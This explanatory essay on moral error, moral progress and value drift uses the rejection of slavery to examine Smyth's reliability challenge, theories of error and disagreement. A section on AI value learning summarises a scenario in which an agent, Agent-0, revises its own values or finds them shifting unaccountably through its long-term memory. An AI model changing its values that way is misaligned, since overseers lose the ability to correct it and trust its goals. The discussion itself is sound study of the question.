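# Moral Error, Moral Progress and Value Drift

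## What are moral error, moral progress and value drift?

People's moral views change over time, and the example philosophers discuss most often is the rejection of slavery. The historian Drescher called slavery "the perennial institution", a phrase that the American Philosophical Association's blog takes up in *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021). It lasted for millennia, and the societies that practised it mostly regarded it as a normal part of life. Very few people would now defend it. Slavery still exists, however, as the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere acknowledges in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, and some of its newer forms are in certain respects worse than the old ones.

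People may have given up that acceptance because they discovered they were wrong, as they once discovered that the earth moves. Or they may have come to care about different things from their ancestors, without either group being mistaken. Much of the confidence in present-day morality depends on which of these happened. The same question has come up in artificial intelligence, where researchers build systems that learn people's values from what they say and choose.

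### Correction and drift

There are three accounts of why a society might abandon a moral view. On one account, the change is a correction, meaning that the view was mistaken and the mistake helps explain why people dropped it. For example, people may have noticed that an argument for slavery would equally justify enslaving them, or learned something about enslaved people that they had been denying.

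Another possibility is undirected drift, in which values change from generation to generation with no steady direction. This resembles a random walk, where each step starts where the last one ended and may go either way. After a hundred steps of equal length, a walker will typically be about ten steps from the starting point, although nothing has pulled the walker there. A society could likewise end up far from its ancestors' morality without having learned anything.

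Directed drift has a steady direction, but the forces behind it do not depend on which values are right. The forces most often suggested are wealth and self-interest. For example, if slavery lost its defenders because wage labour became cheaper for employers, it would have lost them even if there had been nothing wrong with it.

A real change may not fit under just one heading. Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress*, assumes that abolition was progress and asks whether it was driven by individuals with new moral insights or by changes in the economic and social conditions, and in the state of knowledge, under which people judged their own society's norms. She argues that changes in belief and in institutions are deeply intertwined. This makes changes harder to classify, because a change in conditions can help people correct a moral error. For example, cheap printing is an economic condition,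 and it may let more people read a pamphlet describing the hold of a slave ship and learn something true from it.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of explanation for why people hold a belief. A vindicatory explanation shows how people came to accept the belief in a way that gives some reason to think it true, or better than the one it replaced. A debunking explanation shows that the belief's truth played no part in how people came to hold it, which weakens its support. The history of opposition to slavery vindicates that view if it spread by correction but not if it spread by drift of either sort, though slavery might be wrong even then.

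### Two uses of "value drift"

Writers on AI and on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) use "value drift" in more than one way. Contributors to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, define it as change in an individual's or community's values, and add that it can be desirable, since people may become wiser. The Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* extends the term to AI systems, whose goals may shift in ways nobody intended.

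Other people use "value drift" only for bad changes. The student who posted the question *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither* had seen definitions ranging from any change in values to just a loss of motivation to do altruistic things. The student thought the loss of motivation was almost certainly harmful, but found the effect of value change in general much less clear.

From here on, value drift means change in values that is not improvement, whether directed or undirected. If it meant any movement away from present values, the rejection of slavery would be value drift by definition for someone living in 1700, and the term would not help us ask whether that rejection was a correction.

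That definition leaves open whether an improvement that happens by luck counts as progress. The article *Moral Progress* describes an architect who changes the plans for a house at random and happens to arrive at a better design. The architect has not made progress, because progress requires a causal link between the earlier state and the better one. By a similar standard, a society that happens to acquire better values because the price of sugar fell has drifted into them. The result may be very welcome, but nothing about the process favoured better values over worse ones, and the same forces could make the society's values worse next time.

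### Moral progress

Some conceptions of progress are less demanding. *Moral progress: Recent developments* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a broad conception, which counts any morally desirable change, from narrow ones, which count only some. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell hold a narrow conception, on which a change is moral progress only if people brought it about by exercising or improving their moral powers, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation. A terrible tyrant's death from cancer makes the world better, but it isn't moral progress by their standard. The long fall in European violence since about 1450 probably doesn't meet their standard either, at least in large part, because they attribute it mainly to states getting better at keeping the peace, not to people becoming less motivated to kill.

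So the end of slavery could be progress in the broad sense even if economic forces alone caused it. Correction is narrower than progress in either sense, because it concerns beliefs and people's reasons for changing them. People can also behave better without changing their beliefs, by acting more often on the ones they already hold.

Past moral mistakes, if that is what they were, also differ in kind. Abolition is an example of what philosophers call the expansion of the moral circle, in which people grant moral standing to those they used to exclude. Sauer and colleagues list other kinds of moral progress. In "proper demoralization", people stop condemning something that was never wrong, such as lending money at interest or interracial marriage. The opposite happened with workplace sexism, which people once treated as a neutral fact of life and later came to see as wrong. Sometimes people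 lacked a concept they needed. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, its victims had trouble getting others to understand the injustice. An explanation that fits slavery, such as a lack of sympathy for outsiders, may therefore do little to explain why people condemned moneylenders.

### Identifying a mistake and explaining it

Calling an earlier view mistaken is different from explaining the mistake. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth illustrates the distinction in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* (2017) with a child who looks at a stick standing in water and believes it is bent. An adult who replies that the stick is straight has identified an error. To explain it, the adult has to add that the stick is under water, that human vision gives an impression of a bend in such conditions, and that the child has not seen enough cases to learn to allow for it. (The stick looks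 bent because light refracts, or changes direction, as it passes from water into air.) This kind of explanation is a theory of error.

A theory of error assumes that the child is wrong about the stick and explains how the mistake could have come about. It bears on how far anyone should trust the child's belief, but it does not prove that the stick is straight. A theory of error can fail through explanatory symmetry, which occurs when its explanation of other people's supposed mistakes applies equally to one's own beliefs. If the adult had said only that human eyesight is imperfect, the remark would have applied to both of them and given no reason to believe one over the other. Smyth argues that anyone who claims moral knowledge despite widespread disagreement owes a theory of error that avoids this symmetry.

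It is easy, at least for people now, to see that the defenders of slavery were wrong. Explaining their error is harder, because the explanation has to name a condition that misled them but did not mislead slavery's critics in the same way.

Despite its name, moral error theory is a different idea from moral error. It is the thesis that moral claims are systematically false, which the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie defended in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). In *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008), Finlay, who once held the view and now rejects it, breaks it into two claims. One is that moral judgements presuppose an absolute authority, so that moral requirements give everyone reasons to act, whatever they want. The other is that nothing has such authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist to an atheist, who can agree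 that "God loves you" is an attempt to state a fact but deny that anything in the world makes it true. Finlay notes that some moral sentences can still be true under the theory, such as the denial "theft is not morally wrong".

Slavery illustrates the difference between Mackie's error theory and a theory of error in Smyth's sense. If Mackie was right, "slavery is just" and "slavery is unjust" are both false, and for the same reason, so the abolitionists were no more correct than the slaveholders about whether slavery was just. Someone looking for a theory of error in Smyth's sense assumes that one side was right and wants to explain why it got the answer right and the other side didn't.

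### What there is to be mistaken about

Whether the rejection of slavery could be a correction depends partly on what moral claims are. Philosophers disagree about this.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), naturalists among them think moral facts are natural facts, the kind that scientific methods can investigate, while non-naturalists think they are a separate kind of fact, neither natural nor supernatural.

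The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) requires a realist to hold only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. A stricter sense of realism also requires those facts to be independent of what people think. The stricter sense is more useful here because it makes clear how a whole society could be wrong. *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond. If everyone believed the diamond was not made of carbon, they would all be mistaken, whereas if everyone thought it was worth more, it would be worth more.

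Relativists hold that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of "polygamy is wrong", which may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Subjectivists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on an individual instead. On one common version, "stealing is wrong" means only that the speaker disapproves of stealing.

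Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes for or against something and do not primarily describe anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes this view from subjectivism by contrasting a person who boos with one who says she dislikes what she sees. Both express dislike, but only the second reports it.

Realists can most obviously accommodate the idea of moral correction, but others may be able to as well. Smyth observes that relativists, too, have usually tried to avoid concluding that past societies were right about their worst practices.

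### Systems that learn values

In AI research, value learning means having a system infer what people value from their choices, judgements or texts. Developers use this approach because nobody knows how to write a complete list of human values. A common method for the language models behind chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people see two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a scoring model that predicts people's preferences, then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that score highly.

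People's choices are an imperfect guide to their values because people get tired, misread questions or act on false information. Every value-learning method therefore has an error model, which is a set of assumptions about how people's choices and judgements depart from their values, whether or not its designers state them. The simplest assumption is that the departures are random slips, which cancel out over enough comparisons.

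But if the people who compared the answers had lived in a slave-trading port in 1750, many of them would presumably have preferred answers that treated the trade as respectable, and a model trained on their comparisons would have treated it the same way. Allowing for random mistakes in the comparisons would not have helped, because these people meant what they said and their neighbours agreed with them. If such a model then gained lasting influence over how people lived, the result could be value lock-in, where the values of one period become entrenched and nobody can revise them.

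A system might also change its values after training. Westover and Khandelwal helped write a scenario about this for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the scenario, an AI system called Agent-0 has a long-term memory, which it needs to learn about new research topics over months of work. Sometimes Agent-0 thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to a topic such as democracy has changed and is not sure why. The unexplained change looks like drift. The deliberate revision is more plausibly a correction, but careful reasoning from a bad starting point can still lead to a worse view.

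The philosophical and technical problems meet when a learner has to deal with judgements that conflict across time. If developers gave one system comparisons from both 1750 and today, it could average them and arrive at a half-hearted tolerance of slavery that few people in either period held. It could follow the most recent judgements, which gives the right result about slavery but would also copy any later value drift. To treat the newer judgements as corrections of the older ones, it needs a theory of error that explains what went wrong in 1750, in a form a computer can use. Such a theory is simple for sticks in water. A learner that receives reports of bent and straight sticks can discount the misleading ones if it is also told which sticks were in water and that water makes straight sticks look bent. Philosophers and historians still disagree about what the corresponding information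 would be for slavery.

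## Why must a claim to moral knowledge explain why others went wrong?

Smyth's demand for a theory of error, in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, rests on a claim about people's own success. If they can't explain how so many others went wrong, they have no good account of how they themselves got it right, and so they can't claim to have shown that their belief is knowledge. His argument has five steps:

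1. People who claim moral knowledge should be able to show that the way they formed their moral beliefs was likely to produce true ones.
2. To show this, they have to explain why they arrived at true beliefs and not false ones.
3. Their explanation fails if it applies just as well to large numbers of people who arrived at the opposite beliefs.
4. So where disagreement is widespread, they have to find a difference between how they formed their beliefs and how their opponents did.
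5. The difference must give some reason to think that their own way of forming beliefs was the more reliable one.

People who think moral truth depends on human attitudes still need to explain why the slaveholders went wrong, as long as they think the slaveholders were mistaken. The explanation is unnecessary only for people who deny that there was a mistake or who claim no moral knowledge themselves.

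### The reliability challenge

Philosophers call the demand in the first step the reliability challenge. Someone who settled every moral question by tossing a coin would sometimes be right, but even then wouldn't know the answer. To meet the challenge, a person has to give a realistic account of where their central moral beliefs came from that makes most of them look likely to be true. Smyth does not ask for proof. He thinks that lacking such an account seriously weakens a person's claim to knowledge, but doesn't mean they must be unreliable.

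The philosopher Gilbert Harman posed a similar challenge that is easier to meet. He argued that there is no need to believe in moral facts, because they play no part in the best explanation of anything people observe. Some philosophers replied that it would be enough to find one thing that moral facts do explain, such as a belief, an action or a social institution. If the injustice of slavery helped to cause slave revolts, for example, that would answer Harman on this view. But it would be little evidence that people's moral beliefs are generally reliable, just as a thermometer may give one correct reading because of the actual temperature and still be wrong on most days.

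### Suzy and the stick

Smyth explains the middle steps of the argument with an imaginary woman called Suzy, who walks past an aquarium and judges that a stick in it is bent. If someone asks why she trusts this judgement, she can say that she saw the stick and that human eyesight is generally reliable. She then meets 1,000 people with normal eyesight who agree with her and one who thinks the stick is straight. The one dissenter doesn't undermine her explanation, because even a very reliable faculty sometimes goes wrong.

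Next she meets 10,000 more people with normal eyesight who say the stick is straight. The 1,001 people on her side are now only about 9% of the 11,002 total. Suppose Suzy is right that the stick is bent. Human eyesight no longer explains why she is right, because about ten out of every eleven people who looked at the stick got the other answer. A good explanation of an event makes it considerably more likely than the relevant alternatives, but eyesight makes Suzy's answer about ten times less likely than the opposite one.

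The number of people on each side does not determine whether the stick is bent. If it is bent, 10,001 people are wrong. But Suzy has lost her reason for thinking that she judged well, and she can only get it back by finding a further fact that distinguishes the two groups. For example, she might discover that everyone who agreed with her had felt the stick in the water, while everyone else had only looked. Light bending in water does not mislead touch, so this would explain why she was right and they were wrong.

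Not every difference between the groups would help her. If her group came in the morning and the others came in the afternoon, when the light was just as good, the time of day would be no reason to prefer either answer. Similarly, saying "they were born in 1700 and I wasn't" doesn't help unless the person can explain what about being born later put them in a better position to judge.

Smyth's use of numbers is open to the objection that a count of opinions is good evidence about a faculty only if people used it independently. If the 10,000 newcomers had taken the first dissenter's word, their opinions would reveal almost nothing about human eyesight. Moral opinion spreads in much this way. Most people who now reject slavery absorbed their view from their parents and neighbours, and most of its defenders probably did too. Allowing for copying therefore leaves fewer independent opinions on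 both sides and doesn't obviously favour either.

### How disagreement becomes a problem about reliability

Philosophers have long used moral disagreement to argue that there are no moral facts. In the best-known version, Mackie thought it easier to explain the variety of moral codes by people's different ways of life than by most societies having a badly distorted perception of objective values. For instance, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out, this explanation is neutral on whether moral facts exist. People could approve of monogamy out of habit whether or not there was a fact about its merits.

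Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, also thinks that disagreement is weak evidence against moral facts, because moral realists can easily explain it. The realist David Enoch points out that moral questions are complex, that people reason badly and manipulate one another, and that their interests influence their beliefs. This reasonably explains why people in general disagree about morality. But Enoch also has to explain why he disagrees with, say, an eighteenth-century slaveholder. If self-interest and manipulation shape everyone's moral beliefs, they shape Enoch's as well, and he has given a reason to doubt his own side. This is explanatory symmetry again, and Smyth concludes that the argument from disagreement is strongest as a form of the reliability challenge.

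Treating disagreement in this way also avoids having to settle whether people would still disagree if they were fully informed and perfectly rational. Philosophers often ask this, but nobody is in a position to know. If the right action is the one with the best consequences, a fully informed person would have to know every consequence of an action until the end of the universe. Smyth needs only disagreements that people have actually had, provided they concern beliefs that matter a great deal to the person under challenge. Most people could give up a view about a minor point of etiquette without much loss, but not the view that race is irrelevant to a person's moral standing.

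This creates a puzzle for realists, who usually hold that sincere, unbiased people in favourable conditions are very likely to discover moral truths. People in every society have thought sincerely about morality, yet realists accept that whole societies have been wrong about very important matters. The obvious reply is that past conditions were unfavourable. Realists who give this reply then have to name the conditions and show, with historical evidence, that people now are better off in that respect.

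### Is it enough to explain one's own success?

Smyth argues that people who can explain what makes their own moral judgement good must still explain why others went wrong. A critic might object that they can assume everyone who disagreed lacked whatever makes their own judgement good. Smyth replies that this assumption fails whenever both sides have the ability in question, as Suzy and her opponents did, since they could all see. Likewise, a person who credits their moral beliefs to human reason has to explain why slaveholders, who could also reason, went wrong.

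The reply works better when only one side has the ability. A radiologist may see a tumour on a scan where a hundred untrained people see nothing. The difference in training explains why she is right and they are wrong. She doesn't need to know what each of them took the grey patch to be. Smyth's conclusion therefore seems right, but it may be less demanding than it sounds. Sometimes a theory of error need only identify something that one side had and the other lacked, without explaining in detail how the other side went wrong.

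It is hard to identify the moral equivalent of the radiologist's training. Surgeons can check her diagnoses, so there is evidence for her skill apart from her own opinion of the scan. The philosopher William Tolhurst suggested that realists might answer arguments from disagreement by claiming a special ability to detect moral truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he conceded that they would then need a substantial theory of what this ability is. Calling the slaveholders irrational would not help if being rational meant, in part, believing that slavery is wrong, because that would only restate the disagreement.

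### Can people use their moral beliefs to judge who was reliable?

Some philosophers would object to the whole exercise because they think a person with good reasons for a belief may rely on those reasons when deciding who got it wrong. An opponent of slavery could say that slavery causes terrible suffering and denies people control of their own lives, and that anyone unmoved by these excellent reasons to condemn it was a poor judge of morality. On this view, she doesn't need to compare upbringings or historical periods first.

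The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held a view of this kind. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses it through the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true because of their meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because his choice of university was no evidence that the distinction was sound. Dworkin's advice to someone in this position was that if the reasons for their belief are good, they can simply count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it.

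Vavova thinks this can't be right in general. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data about whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data compelling. The experimenters later write to say that subliminal cues made half the participants misread the data, and that they can't reveal which half. The participant now has a 50% chance of having misread it. It would be absurd for the participant to reply that she must have been in the unaffected half because the data clearly show that pets help, since she now has reason to doubt her reading of the data.

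Vavova proposes that people should revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent, in her sense, if it does not rest on the belief itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. The mere possibility of error is not enough. The participant must worry because she has learned that her chance of error is high, but the experimenter may keep her confidence unchanged because she has learned no such thing about herself.

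Vavova's principle is close to Smyth's, but it places the burden of proof differently. Vavova requires people to revise a belief when they have independent evidence that they are unreliable, whereas Smyth requires them to produce evidence that they are reliable before they claim to have vindicated the belief. The difference matters when there is no independent evidence either way about whether people in 1750 or people now are better placed to judge slavery. Someone could then perhaps go on believing that slavery is wrong while admitting that they can't show their belief to be knowledge.

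They would have more reason to doubt their view if they had positive reason to think the two groups equally well placed. Cohen considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their graduates were strikingly split. Vavova thinks these two facts together probably did give him good reason for doubt. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks that everyone simply absorbs the morality of their own time, and that no period is better than another for learning morality, has reason to doubt their own view of slavery.

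### The dispute over neutral ground

Philosophers debate how much of their own reasoning people should set aside when others disagree with them. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle he calls Independence, which holds that I should not use the reasoning behind my view to decide how seriously to take someone who disagrees with it. In his example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become much less confident in their answers, and neither should treat her own calculation as evidence that the other made a mistake.

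Philosophers who accept this are called conciliationists, and their opponents hold steadfast views. One form of conciliationism is the Equal Weight view, whose name comes from Adam Elga's work. In the version Thomas Kelly attacks, people who disagree with an equally reliable peer should split the difference. Kelly imagines one person who gives a claim a probability of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and a peer who has misread the same evidence and gives it 0.8. Splitting the difference takes them both to 0.5, and Kelly objects that the person who read the evidence correctly shouldn't have to move as far as the one who misread it. Christensen replies that the disagreement is only one piece of evidence. The original evidence still gives the person who misread it a further reason to revise, so the two are not equally rational at 0.5. But he accepts that the person who read it correctly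 should move to 0.5.

An abolitionist who had reasoned perfectly would not have to become half convinced by a slaveholder if she had an independent reason to think him less reliable. For example, if his income depended on slavery and hers didn't, she could point this out without assuming that slavery was wrong.

Another of Christensen's restaurant cases helps show what sort of reason the abolitionist needs. This time I work out the bill on paper, check it several times with a good calculator, and get $43 every time. My friend seems to have done the same but announces $45. Christensen thinks I can remain confident. Careful checking almost never produces two different answers, so something odd has probably happened. I know that I'm not joking or only pretending to check, but I can't rule out that she is. I could have worked out this reasoning before seeing the bill, because it depends on how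 I reached my answer and not on what the answer was. Similarly, the abolitionist's explanation ought not to assume the moral view in dispute. "I listened to people who had been enslaved, and he refused to" could meet that requirement, but "I recognised that all people are equal, and he didn't" could not.

It is difficult to justify judgements of moral progress without circularity. Philip Kitcher and Elizabeth Anderson have both tried, but Blunden and Lane argue that both assume moral universalism, roughly the view that everyone counts morally whatever group they belong to. Universalism is itself a moral view that became widespread only recently, so a defender of slavery had no reason to grant it. A stricter rule that excluded every moral belief would also cause a problem, because it would leave people with little basis for telling good moral judgement from bad.

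Epistemologists have not settled whether Independence is correct. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents new counterexamples to it and defends a revised version, and *more hope for conciliationism* treats it as an open question whether evidence about one's own reliability should affect one's other beliefs at all. Smyth acknowledges that his argument would fail if a strong steadfast view were right, and he doesn't try to refute such views. But on such views, a slaveholder who was convinced that he had excellent reasons could dismiss the abolitionists just as they dismissed him. A steadfast philosopher can reply that only the abolitionists' reasons were good, which may be true but is little help to someone trying to find out which side they are on.

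It also matters whose opinions count. Sarah McGrath, who argues that people lack knowledge on hotly contested moral questions, does not treat someone with a very unusual opinion as a peer. Defenders of slavery are clearly unusual among people alive today, but its critics might be unusual among everyone who has ever lived. Smyth includes the dead, which seems reasonable, since a person's judgement doesn't become worse evidence about human judgement when they die. But if the dead count, present agreement about slavery can't by itself answer his challenge.

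### One explanation or many

Later philosophers who cite Smyth seem more interested in particular explanations than in his general argument that people need one. In *Why Do We Disagree about our Obligations to the Poor?* (2019), Seipel doubts that disagreement about helping the world's poorest people comes down to disagreement about non-moral matters. Smyth offers his own history of values in *A genealogy of emancipatory values* (2020). Zhou objects in *Moral Progress and Grand Narrative Genealogy* (2024) that this history does not clearly show whether the judgements it explains are credible. He also criticises two other sweeping histories and recommends studying each change of belief separately.

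If Zhou is right, people may be unable to meet the reliability challenge for all their moral beliefs at once. They might have a good explanation of why slaveholders went wrong but none of why earlier generations condemned lending at interest. They would then have a stronger claim to knowledge about slavery than about moneylending, even if they felt equally sure of both.

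## Which explanations of past moral mistakes hold up?

Philosophers have offered several explanations of why people accepted slavery and the subordination of women. Smyth, in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, rejects all of them. He argues that none both accounts for a wide range of the mistakes people actually made and applies to past people without applying equally to people now. Some do better than he allows, at least for particular groups at particular times, and other philosophers have proposed explanations he did not consider. Three years later, Smyth offered one himself.

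### Two mistakes that lasted for millennia

European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, 10–15% of them died on the voyage, which would be 1.2 to 1.8 million people. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the trade at all believed nobody could change it. In the late 1780s, a small group of activists in London began campaigning against it, and their movement spread surprisingly quickly. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Anthis and Anthis (*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, 2017) studied the campaign for lessons that opponents of animal farming could use.

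The subordination of women ended later, where it has ended at all. Most past cultures defended a husband's right to abuse his wife, and women were the last traditionally oppressed group to gain full rights in European nations, as Smyth notes in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*.

A good theory of error has to explain both why these mistakes were so common for so long and why people stopped when they did. The timing is hard to explain for slavery. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many earlier civilisations had questioned slavery, and that slaves had sometimes attacked it, but he knows of no lasting moral campaign against it before the British one.

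### False beliefs about the facts

Perhaps people in the past shared our basic moral principles but got their facts wrong. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse attributes much sexist and racist belief to factual errors about traits such as intelligence and the ability to reason. David Brink similarly traces many moral disagreements to disagreements about non-moral facts. On this account, a man who denied women the vote may have agreed that people who reason equally well deserve equal treatment, but thought that women reasoned less well.

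This explanation doesn't apply equally to people now if they have better evidence about women's abilities. Smyth objects that it explains too little, because a fact that could justify a belief may not be what causes it. He imagines someone who says that cockroaches are awful and ought to be exterminated and, when asked why, answers that they spread disease. This could justify the belief, given the premise that anything that spreads disease ought to be exterminated. But the cause is probably disgust, and if a biologist proved that cockroaches were harmless, the person would probably still want them dead. Likewise, the false claims people made in defence of slavery may have had little to do with why they accepted it.

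One way to test whether a moral mistake rests on a factual one is to correct the factual belief and see whether the moral belief changes. In experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people often stayed confident in a basic moral judgement even after learning that their stated reasons for it were unsound.

American slaveholders similarly filled volumes with claims that slaves were happier than wage workers in the north, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson recalls in Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). Yet slaves kept escaping to the north, and no stream of free workers went south asking to become slaves. The slaveholders knew about the escapes, since they were losing the slaves, but kept making the claim. Their belief that slaves were content looks more like the remark about disease than the real cause of their view of slavery.

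A rationalisation can still mislead other people. A London shopkeeper who had never seen a plantation might have tolerated slavery because planters assured him that the slaves were content. The planters' excuse would then have caused his mistake. Smyth's objection to factual error as an explanation therefore seems strongest for slaveholders, and weaker for the much larger number of people who knew about slavery only from others.

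He also doubts that "human" and "rational" are purely factual concepts. Many Enlightenment philosophers wrote about the rights of all humans without condemning slavery, and Smyth thinks they used "human" more narrowly when the subject was race or sex. If so, their disagreement with abolitionists about who was fully human was partly moral from the start. Besides, people only began looking for complex psychological justifications for their hostility to other groups in the eighteenth century. Earlier hostility sometimes rested on fairly accurate beliefs. According to one leading history, for example, medieval Christians were hostile to Islam because they resented and envied its real cultural and military success.

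Even where a factual error did influence people, it can't have been their only error. Few people now think that greater intelligence gives someone the right to own another person. Even if a slaveholder had been right that his slaves were less intelligent than he was, he would still have been wrong to own them.

### Self-interest, class and religion

Slaveholders made money from slavery, and husbands benefited from their wives' obedience. The philosopher Richard Boyd argues that class interests distort moral thinking, citing the divine right of kings, which greatly benefited a small elite but did little for most people's welfare. Brink adds individual self-interest, which leads people to misjudge who should bear the burdens of an arrangement, and organised religion, which he thinks has hindered moral inquiry. The story of Eve's sin, for instance, must have strengthened many people's contempt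 for women.

Smyth accepts that these forces explain a lot of past moral belief, but he objects that neither philosopher gives evidence that the forces have weakened. The political theorist Judith Shklar described liberalism as a response by the lower and middle classes to the threat of terror from their rulers. If she was even partly right, class interest helped produce the belief in equality too. Smyth adds that this belief grew out of the religious doctrine that all souls are equal before God, so religion influenced both sides.

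Smyth undermines that last point in a later paper. He observes that the doctrine coexisted for well over a thousand years with some of the worst institutions of oppression ever devised, and concludes that it can't have been a major cause of the change. If he is right, we can infer little about why people opposed slavery from the religious language they often used.

Smyth also objects to naturalists such as Boyd and Brink, who think that true moral beliefs are roughly those that match the norms that would do most for people's welfare. Scholars commonly explain the persistence of religion and hierarchy by saying that they hold societies together, so Smyth thinks it odd for naturalists to blame them for leading people away from moral truth. But a society can be stable and still make most of its members miserable. Naturalists can consistently say that slavery held some societies together and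 also did terrible harm to people's welfare.

A more serious problem is that people on both sides of a moral question have interests. An enslaved woman had at least as strong an interest in ending slavery as her owner had in keeping it. If self-interest always made people's moral judgement unreliable, hers would have been unreliable too. But she knew from experience what being enslaved was like, while her owner's position gave him a reason not to find out. Anyone who explains a moral mistake by self-interest therefore has to show how the interest kept someone from learning something.

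### Inconsistent reasoning

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a kind of inconsistency that may lie behind some moral mistakes. Someone thinks one act is permissible and another is wrong, believes the two differ only in certain respects, and feels those respects don't matter morally. At least one of these views has to change. In Peter Singer's example, most people would save a child drowning nearby but feel free to ignore a starving child far away, although they don't think distance matters in itself.

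On this theory, people in the past were worse at noticing such conflicts. A Briton who would have been outraged to see a neighbour enslaved might never have asked why an African should be treated differently.

The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet argued both for women's rights and against slavery. He thought women should have equal rights immediately, but his plan for ending slavery would have kept most people born into slavery at the time enslaved for decades. He acknowledged that slavery grievously violated slaves' rights, but he feared that sudden emancipation would ruin the economy and the slaveholders. Anderson, speaking to the Prindle Institute for Ethics, attributes the difference between his two positions to bias.

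Consistency reasoning can show people that something has to change, but not what. Smyth presses this well-known weakness. Someone troubled by Singer's example could decide that distance matters after all. Many past societies thought it mattered morally whether a person came from the same place, so they could ignore distant strangers without inconsistency. Smyth sees no evidence that people in the past were less consistent than people now. Singer's example supports him, since Singer was trying to expose inconsistency in his own contemporaries.

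The theory works better for people who hold other principles they are unwilling to give up. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes a slaveholder named Brisbane who found that he couldn't refute the argument against slavery without rejecting his republican principles. He could have given up those principles, but they mattered a great deal to him. An ancient Greek who believed that some people were slaves by nature did not face that choice. Consistency reasoning may therefore help explain why slavery became harder to defend in the age of the American Revolution, but not why people had accepted it for millennia.

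Philosophers disagree about how often arguments of this kind change people's minds. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, think that consistency reasoning has helped to change attitudes to gay rights and meat consumption, and that reasoning works best within social networks. Anderson is more pessimistic about the arguments made against American slavery. In her account, white abolitionists appealed to principles such as the Golden Rule, but slavery's defenders disputed how the principles applied. Inviting slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves didn't work much better.

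### Failure to see what is self-evident

Intuitionists believe that some basic moral principles are self-evident, meaning that anyone who fully understands them is justified in believing them without argument. Such a principle need not be obvious. One example is the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that everyone's welfare is equally valuable. Defenders of slavery and of male dominance gave some people's welfare much less weight than others', so on this view they must have failed to grasp the axiom.

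If an axiom about welfare is self-evident, it is hard to explain how earlier generations failed to see it. As Smyth points out, they can't have reasoned badly, because people are supposed to know the axiom without inferring it from anything. They also can't have overlooked the evidence for it, since it needs none. The intuitionist W. D. Ross suggested that they lacked the moral maturity to consider such principles properly. But unless "maturity" means more than having the right moral views, Ross has only restated that they were wrong. It is also hard to believe that most people in the ancient world were unable to understand a short sentence about welfare.

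An intuitionist could say instead that past people understood the axiom but never thought hard about it, because they took inequality for granted. Smyth answers that people now take equality for granted, so they rarely think hard about inegalitarian principles either. This reply seems right, though limited.

Condorcet is a problem for any explanation based on lack of understanding, since he understood that slaves had rights and was still willing to make them wait for freedom. Brown suggests on the podcast Revolution 250 that people needed little insight to see that slavery was wrong, but its benefits made this easy to overlook. If he is right, people had the understanding they needed, and a theory of error has to explain why they didn't use it.

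### Choosing not to know

Michele Moody-Adams offers an explanation she calls affected ignorance. She thinks people often choose not to know something morally important that they could easily find out. For example, someone who bought sugar in 1790 might have refused to read pamphlets about how it was produced, and a husband might have avoided asking whether his wife was content.

Benson doubts that this fits everyone. In *Culture and Responsibility*, he suggests that Aristotle's aristocratic surroundings may have hidden the evidence that enslaved people could reason as well as anyone. Aristotle could then have defended slavery without refusing to examine it. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* offers a third explanation, that moral ignorance often comes from vice. A callous person, for instance, may fail to notice suffering without deciding to ignore it. But if being callous partly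 means not caring about slaves, this explanation has the same weakness as Ross's appeal to maturity.

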